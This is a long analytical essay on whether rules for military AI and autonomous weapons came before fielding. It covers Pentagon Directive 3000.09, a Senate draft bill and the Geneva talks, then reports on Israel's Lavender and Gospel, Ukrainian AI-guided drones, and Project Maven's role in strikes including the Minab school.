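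Bode and Watts reply that the supposedly safe limits on air defences have failed, and that people died as a result. In 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, and in 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. The two attacks killed 474 people. In both cases the launcher's crew seems to have lacked a full picture of civilian air traffic. This is a good argument against treating air defence as harmless, but it does not show that standards from air defence spread to other weapons.

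Bode finds a similarly reduced human role in loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and in decision-support systems. The resemblance alone doesn't show that one practice led to the other, since the pressure to act quickly could have produced each separately. Decision support is the better test because an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets usually faces no incoming missile that forces an answer within seconds. If officers approve targets that quickly anyway, as some reportedly did in Gaza, the necessity that excuses a Phalanx crew cannot explain their speed. They would more likely be acting on the idea that a brief approval is enough.

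## Have governments written rules for autonomous weapons ahead of fielding them?

The United States issued its main rules for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The rules chiefly concern weapons that go out and attack targets they have picked themselves, and there is still no public evidence that the United States has fielded one. The directive is therefore the best evidence for the view that written rules come first. But it exempted most of the automated weapons that American forces already used, and nobody outside the government can identify a weapon that it stopped or changed. Other governments' policies are vaguer, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rule in twelve years.

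### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense has a directive, a standing order to the whole department, that covers autonomous weapons from design to use. The first edition was *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and the current one, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, called the original "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems", according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

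Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that searches a stretch of road for an hour and dives into any armoured vehicle its software recognises. The directive classes it as an autonomous weapon because the drone selects the vehicle, even though a person chooses the road and the hour. If a soldier sent the drone after a particular column of tanks instead, it would be semi-autonomous, and the army would face much less demanding requirements under the directive.

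The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. An officer can exercise this judgment before launch. Checking that civilians have left the area before sending the drone may be enough, even though nobody approves the strike itself.

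The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in a note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic that the requirement does not mean such systems have a human in the loop, that is, a person choosing each target. A defence official claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the directive's text does not require this.

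Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. Flexibility has a reasonable defence, since a rule strict enough for the road drone would make a ship's last-ditch gun useless. But the Pentagon could have kept the level flexible and still specified what the officer must know before launch.

Other parts of the directive are firmer and apply at the design stage. A weapon must be designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off.

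The army would also need approval from senior officials twice.

1. **Before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. It must leave room for human judgment, keep to the intended time and area, and account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review, and the army must have a plan for testing.
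2. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three check results. Testers must have tried the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers must have finished their review, and operators must have adequate training and doctrine.

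The last condition requires doctrine to come before the weapon, the reverse of how the British army introduced the tank. If the Pentagon follows its directive, the road drone will have doctrine before any unit receives it. The US Army can't avoid this by calling the drone a prototype, because "fielding" covers any weapon in operational use, however the Pentagon bought it. The term excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

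The directive also partly addresses whether a software update makes a weapon new. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A supplier's routine update probably wouldn't require new reviews, although it would still need testing.

### Did the exemptions ratify existing weapons?

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, and American forces already had weapons of each kind in 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who signed the 2023 edition, said the military had been integrating autonomous systems "for decades" and gave Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as examples. C4ISRNet's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*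 describes another example, MALD, an air-launched decoy that can also jam radar and has been in service since 2012.

| Exempt since 2012 | Conditions | Existing weapons of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A person selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Homing missiles |
| Supervised defence of bases and crewed ships or vehicles | An operator can intervene, the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle, and the weapon does not select humans as targets | Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot |
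| Non-lethal electronic attack | Only against equipment | The jamming version of MALD |
| Mines, which the directive does not cover at all | None | Land and sea mines |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. The exemptions describe existing practice, and they let forces carry on with it.

Under both editions, a commander who wants to use an exempt weapon outside the conditions of its exemption needs specific approval. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs no senior review, but a gun that automatically targets soldiers does. In 2012 guns that automatically target soldiers were mostly hypothetical for American forces, so the rule for them came before the weapons.

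The 2023 edition tightened one rule by adding the geographical limit on attacks, but it loosened others. It exempted weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which the navy and army were starting to buy. It also dropped the 2012 edition's design rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by drones. Under that rule, a drone that lost its radio link must not start picking targets that no authorised person had selected.

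Even with the omission, a drone that is meant to pick its own targets after losing the link counts as autonomous and needs both reviews. But the directive sorts weapons by how the Pentagon intends to use them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. In 2012 engineers had to make sure that the drone could not choose new targets by itself, but since 2023 an order not to use that ability may be enough, and a later order can reverse it.

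The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 wording did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 wording omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons.

### How often has the Pentagon used the review?

The Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons was apparently never used in its first ten years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process. Since the 2023 rewrite of the rules, officials have refused to say whether any weapon has gone through it. One official told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the process had started but that the details were classified.

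Breaking Defense offered two explanations for the 2019 statement: nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. If nobody had proposed one, that could be an effect of the directive. A former official of the office that rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 text prohibited autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service was still explaining in 2026 that American policy does not prohibit them. So the directive may have restrained the services for a decade because people misunderstood it, and the rewrite was partly meant to clear up that misunderstanding.

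Companies may also have kept an operator in control so that their weapons would count as semi-autonomous and avoid a Pentagon review. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can find, track and attack targets by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Other possible reasons for keeping an operator are that customers want a person to decide and that the software is not good enough to do without one. Just Security notes that policies of restraint often come from such technical limits.

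Proof would be a programme file showing that a service redesigned or dropped a weapon because of the directive. If such files exist, they are not public. Congress is in a better position than outsiders to find out. It requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the 2026 defence act added a duty to report waivers within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. (AGORA is an online collection of AI laws and policies.)

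The United States wrote its rule for using offensive autonomous weapons before fielding them, but there is no proof that the rule changed behaviour. The best public evidence that it did is one official's recollection of the rule being misread, and that official had a reason to stress how badly the old text needed replacing.

### The 2026 rewrite and the dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but also calls for reliable and controllable systems. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

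In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update might limit testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the military would still insist on reliable weapons. That is probably true, since troops do not want drones that might attack them. But a weapon that reliably hits the category of target it was built to hit can still endanger civilians if someone has defined that category too broadly.

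The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons need review. The basic definition is less disputed than it seems, and the arguments are about borderline cases. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds that the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use much the same definition, and that it covers ordinary weapons that are decades old.

One ambiguity concerns the "specific target group" that a person may assign to a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group an officer chose or are now choosing their own targets. The swarm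 needed two senior reviews if the drones are choosing, but none if the officer's choice still applies.

Another difficulty concerns weapons with several modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons fit more than one American definition, depending on the setting. The directive handles this fairly well for new weapons, because it requires the reviews for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless an exemption applies, but only if the Pentagon intends to use that mode.

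*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the most far-reaching proposal. It would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not currently apply to most decision-support software. If the Pentagon accepted the proposal, software that now has the fewest rules would face the strictest review. It would be hard to decide which software to include, because a headquarters uses many programs, from maps to weather forecasts, that affect a strike without choosing its target.

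### The Senate's text for the 2027 defence bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the language to a proposal by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), opens with a policy on "maximizing autonomy", and the committee also urged the Pentagon to use more autonomy.

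The draft would require systems to:

- let a human operator supervise them, and give that operator the data to do so
- have a means of stepping in or ending an attack, and a fail-safe that returns control to a person
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also require the Pentagon to keep a repository of incidents, including near misses. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would turn existing policy into law, since the American government said in 2022 that it would keep a person in the loop for such decisions. The draft would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, as a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do.

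Parts of the draft only copy the directive, including the undefined phrase about human judgment. Copying them into law still has a purpose when the president has ordered a rewrite of the directive, because the Pentagon can change a directive by itself but not a law. The features the draft requires, by contrast, would place real limits on design in advance, and the supervision requirement could matter a great deal. The former official writing in War on the Rocks argues that forces need AI-enabled weapons because jamming cuts the radio link to remotely piloted ones. An operator cannot supervise or stop a drone that is out of contact, so a strict reading of the draft would rule out the use for which autonomy is most valuable. The Pentagon would probably press for a looser reading.

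The draft is also weak on enforcement. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate bill is a draft and has not constrained anything. NOTUS reported in June that it had not reached the Senate floor, and Liang wrote in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today* that its final passage was uncertain. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account.

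### Who will write doctrine for Autonomous Warfare Command?

The Pentagon meanwhile began reorganising its forces around these weapons. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes.

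*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable set on 30 November. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

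None of the milestones that Vincent reports concerns doctrine. Directive 3000.09 makes the individual services responsible for it, along with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who publishes the doctrine they share. The new command may take over part of this work. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the directive already gives doctrine duties to Special Operations Command, which has such authorities. In June, before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate committee's draft proposed a robotics command whose tasks would include doctrine.

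The Joint Chiefs nominally allow 300 days to revise a joint publication, and the October deadline falls 305 days after the memo. On that schedule, staff who started on the day of the memo would finish five days early. If they wait for a commander, they will miss the deadline by at least a month, even if the Senate confirms that person immediately. The command will more likely open with the services' own manuals, and perhaps a stopgap joint doctrine note, than with a revised joint publication.

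The career fields are due before the doctrine. Rosen found that a new way of fighting takes hold once officers can win promotion by specialising in it. By 2027 the command will have people whose careers depend on autonomous weapons, and these specialists are likely to write the first doctrine for the weapons. They will know the subject well but have little reason to propose limits.

The Joint Staff revised its joint doctrine on choosing targets in 2026. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying a Western report in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the doctrine describes current practice as action that humans initiate and anticipates a move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. If the account is accurate, the doctrine sets no condition for that change.

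### Allies and rivals

In 2011 the British defence ministry described an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher level intent and direction", according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University. No weapon could do that, so a promise not to build one would not have constrained the ministry. Its more realistic 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepts that people can be involved by setting the weapon's limits in advance. The Royal Navy already used Phalanx this way, and the policy would probably permit the road drone as well. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, among them lawfulness, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. Four years later it bought a version of the Maven targeting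 software, and nothing suggests that the principles altered the purchase.

China said in Geneva in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if the weapon cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways its makers do not expect. No army wants a weapon like that, so the ban would not affect anything an army is likely to buy. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, which would require no change in Russian practice. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without radio contact. Neither country is known to have held back a weapon because of its stated position.

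### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Geneva talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2019 the group completed eleven guiding principles, which governments then endorsed. Under the principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The law of armed conflict applies in full, and states should assess risks during design and check whether a new weapon is lawful. Most of the principles restated duties governments already had, and none required a government to change a weapon.

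The group later worked on a draft known as the rolling text, which has two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of armed conflict. This adds little, since using them is already illegal. The second would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other autonomous weapons, through measures such as limits on the types of target and on how long and how widely a weapon may operate. This goes further than current law because governments would have to impose some limits of this kind on every system. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

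Ahead of the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed writing rules for autonomous weapons before they are fielded, but did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference, which needed consensus, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

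Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, including Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups, argue mainly that governments should act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Later rules can still help, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions show. But the major military powers joined neither ban, and they are the governments that a treaty on autonomous weapons would most need to restrain.

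A treaty would outlast changes of government. Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 with a single paragraph and a 90-day deadline, whereas leaving a treaty takes longer and is more public. Supporters of a treaty also share the Red Cross's moral objection to letting an algorithm decide who dies.

Opponents reply that automation may save civilians. An American paper submitted in 2018 argued that automated identification and tracking could help weapons hit military targets more accurately and cause less accidental harm. Navigation and homing have done this in the past, but tests are needed to show whether software that selects its own targets will do the same. The argument counts against a complete ban, but much less against the rolling text, which would allow accurate weapons as long as people limited where and when they operated.

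The United States has applied a definition of autonomous weapons to its own forces since 2012, and its main critics use much the same one. Opponents nevertheless say that governments cannot regulate what they cannot define. The Lieber Institute article, published by a centre at West Point, cites a lack of technical knowledge and of agreement about what autonomy means. Some weapons will be hard to classify, but that was true under every earlier weapons treaty and is a reason to draft the rules carefully.

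Cheating is a more serious objection. A drone that needs an operator's approval to strike can look identical to one that does not, and a technician may be able to turn the first into the second with new software. Inspectors therefore could not count autonomous weapons as they count missiles or chemical stocks. Armies could easily do without blinding lasers, but they have a strong use for drones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio. A government that expects its rivals to cheat would give up an advantage by complying.

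That objection weakens the case for a treaty to stop the weapons from being built. It does less to weaken the case for rules on how forces use them, because investigators can sometimes establish afterwards where a weapon flew, how long it searched and what it hit. The records that the Senate committee wants American weapons to keep would make that easier.

Activists say that drones able to strike without an operator have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, so a treaty agreed now would still set rules in advance. A treaty is much less likely to take effect before the drones are in wide use. The experts have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, which governments would then have to negotiate and adopt. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years after adoption to enter into force. On a similar schedule, binding rules from Geneva would take effect in about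 2031 at the earliest.

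## Where AI went into combat, who wrote the rules for its use?

Israel, Ukraine and the United States used AI in combat before publishing any rule on how troops should use it. Older rules, including the law of armed conflict and each military's procedure for approving strikes, applied from the first day. But in all three countries, someone in authority relaxed those rules or cut the staff who applied them.

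### Israel in Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to bomb. Former intelligence officers said it did so "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. Lavender rates people. The main source on it is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

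According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many traits they shared with known militants. A high score made someone a potential target. Fortune (2024) reported that the list at one point had as many as 37,000 names and that the data behind it included some civil defence workers, but said it could not verify the account. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a man on the list went home, often to his family.

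The Israeli military was using Gospel by May 2021, during its eleven-day war with Hamas. Sullivan writes that AI tools raised the number of targets the military could find in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Lavender came into wide use after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, analysts checked several hundred names on Lavender's list by hand and judged 90% of them correct, and that the army then approved the list for general use.

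If that is right, somebody did test Lavender, accept the result and authorise its use. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes the report that the army considered a 10% error rate tolerable, and finds no sign of a process for correcting the model during the war. On a list of 37,000, that rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. The true figure could be higher, because a check by the army's own analysts would miss any mistake they shared with the software.

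Officers who received the names reportedly did not have to find out why the software had chosen a man or look at the raw intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to confirm that it was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The sources also told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that it several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

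The Israeli military denied much of this. In a reply in the AI Incident Database, it said that it did not use AI to identify or predict who was a militant, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to UPI (2024), a spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. UPI doubted that the word "database" changed much, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military also rejected "outright" the idea that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. On its web page about the two tools, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) objects that the press relied on unidentified sources.

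The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the military mostly describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. For example, a 20-second glance at a file counts, on paper, as an examination. The accounts do contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant and on whether the army told officers that they could skip the checks.

The limits on civilian harm are better documented. The New York Times reported in December 2024, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 people, that Israel's high command issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, during the Hamas attack. The order let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules of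 engagement had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

So the most important limit in this campaign was a written rule from senior command, and it came before Lavender was widely used. But permission to attack every junior fighter has little effect if an army can find only a few of them, and Lavender supplied more names.

Sullivan shows how the law can permit this kind of growth. Commanders must weigh the civilian deaths they expect from each strike against its military gain, but nobody has to total the expected deaths across strikes. If software finds ten times as many lawful targets, the number of civilians an army may lawfully kill also rises about tenfold, even if the software makes no mistakes. According to the Times, the Israeli command set a total limit of 500 civilians a day, then dropped it two days later.

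In November 2023 the Israeli military began requiring special permission for the riskier strikes on low-ranking fighters. It does not appear to have published any rule on how long an officer must spend reviewing a name from Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the digital tools Israel was using in Gaza depended on faulty data and inexact approximations, but nobody outside the military has been able to measure how often the tools were wrong.

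### Ukraine: drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, drones cause roughly 70–80% of battlefield casualties, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025). Most attack drones need a radio link to carry video to the pilot and commands back. Jamming often breaks this link during the final approach, as do hills and buildings when the drone descends, and an ordinary drone then usually misses.

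A guidance module uses fairly simple AI to keep a drone on target after it loses its link to the pilot. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then follows that patch of the picture and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the pilot can no longer see anything. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

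*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among the AI-enabled weapons already deployed. In October 2023, the Saker Scout's maker told New Scientist that the drone had attacked on its own, on a small scale.

These drones were not all fielded on a single date, because units choose much of their own equipment. The government awards units points for hits they confirm on video, and units can exchange the points for drones in an online market. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A gain that large gives units under heavy jamming a strong reason to adopt the technology without an order.

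Some units use drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable instead. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable adds weight and can snag. A unit's choice of drone therefore determines whether a person can still call off the attack in the last few seconds, and units probably choose based on range, price and supply.

The law of armed conflict binds Ukrainian pilots, and Ukraine must review new weapons because it has joined Additional Protocol I. Beyond these obligations, Bondar said in spring 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, because "what they currently need is something very efficient that can kill Russians". The digital ministry had issued only a white paper without legal force. According to Bondar, the ministry wrote that it aimed not to limit military AI and wished to comply with international law. Ukraine appears to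 have published no binding rule on these drones by late 2026, though secret orders may exist.

Ukraine's lack of a rule for AI guidance seems to be a choice, because the government did restrict another technology during the war. Kreps recounts that Ukrainian soldiers had come to rely on commercial messaging apps, and that in September 2024 the government banned one of them, Telegram, on state-issued devices because Russia could exploit it. Using Telegram put Ukraine's own forces at risk, whereas AI guidance mainly puts other people at risk and helps Ukrainian units hit their targets.

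That leaves manufacturers and soldiers to set the standard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian firms still leave the final decision to strike to a person, and that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of camouflaged targets. Given that poor performance, the firms may leave the decision to a person only until the software improves.

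Soldiers disagree about how much to leave to the software. One drone commander told AI Frontiers that AI should only guide munitions to coordinates that someone has programmed in advance, and another soldier wanted a person involved in every process. A third, Illia, called automated guidance "awesome" but had seen it lock on to a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". A tracker follows a shape but cannot identify it. After the link drops, nobody can correct the tracker if the pilot marked the wrong car or the software switches to another one.

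The instructions Ukraine did change made strikes easier. AI Frontiers reports that after Russian troops attacked in civilian clothes and vehicles, Ukraine revised its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. Nobody has published figures on how often guided drones hit the wrong people.

### The United States: Project Maven before Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as software that found objects in drone video. The current version, the Maven Smart System, was built by the data company Palantir and combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted messages and other sources on one screen. It can suggest targets, match each with a nearby unit and a munition, and pass the plan on. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described doing all this with a few clicks (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In late 2024, Anthropic's language model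 Claude became part of the system, on terms that later led to a dispute.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), citing a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that American forces were using Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software spotted a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, described the dead men as farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim, and the public did not learn of Maven's part in the attack until 2026.

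The military first publicly linked Maven to individual strikes in 2024, after raids in Iraq, according to Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. By then units had been using it for six years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the public argument over the programme in 2018, when Google withdrew as its technology partner after protests over AI targeting. At the time, the military had not said which strikes Maven had supported, so critics could not point to its results.

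Maven operated under the targeting procedure the Pentagon wrote for all strikes, in which analysts propose a target, lawyers examine it, staff estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander decides. The Pentagon has not published any rule on how much checking a recommendation from Maven needs, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover most software of this kind. A special rule might have been useful, since Livingstone reports that in 2024 data Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

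In a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi examined whether Maven's arrival affected civilians in Somalia. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to American forces and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. At the earlier average rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more frequent strikes account for roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths.

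The rest is hard to attribute to Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so commanders there no longer needed near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The Intercept acknowledges this, and that the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. The figures do count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, and Shabibi found no evidence for it.

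### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by the White House's count American forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press accounts that by July Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. The war had not ended by late November.

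On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead run from about 150 to 175. Fragments matched the Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that the United States was the only combatant known to have it. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

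Nearly everyone who has looked into the strike blames old information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Pentagon's target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. It adds that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database. CNN's sources said analysts could not update all the entries before the attack, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Most of this comes from anonymous officials, though satellite pictures confirm the wall.

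Accounts differ on how much AI contributed.

*People made the mistake without AI.* *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others, mostly unnamed, who said the base was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. People would have checked it again in the day or two before the attack. Officials likewise told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

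In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who blamed the strike on an Iranian school on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI and the officials cited several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

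Planners may have set the software up badly. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal commentary, argues that such software can flag old data and prompt a new review of the site. If so, either nobody switched that function on or somebody ignored its warnings.

The government had removed a safeguard. ProPublica reports that under Defence Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon dissolved its civilian protection mission and forced out staff, including the targeting adviser Wes Bryant.

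All four can be true. A site can be on an old list made by people and still reach a commander because software ranked it highly. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. No serious account contradicts that, and the disagreement is about how much the person knew and how long they had to decide.

Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. A UN mission has meanwhile found grounds to believe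 that the strike was a war crime.

In March, in the first important document after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. Hudson points out that no rule requires the military to pause and order an independent audit after AI-supported strikes do grave harm to civilians.

### Did existing rules fail, or were rules missing?

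Those who see continuity with earlier wars say armed forces did not need a new rule to avoid bombing a school, because the law already required commanders to verify that a target was military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to meet the long-standing legal duty to take all feasible precautions. Bryant, who called in thousands of strikes before advising the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that Minab was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". In Bryant's experience, old imagery was common, and a targeter was supposed to treat it as a starting point.

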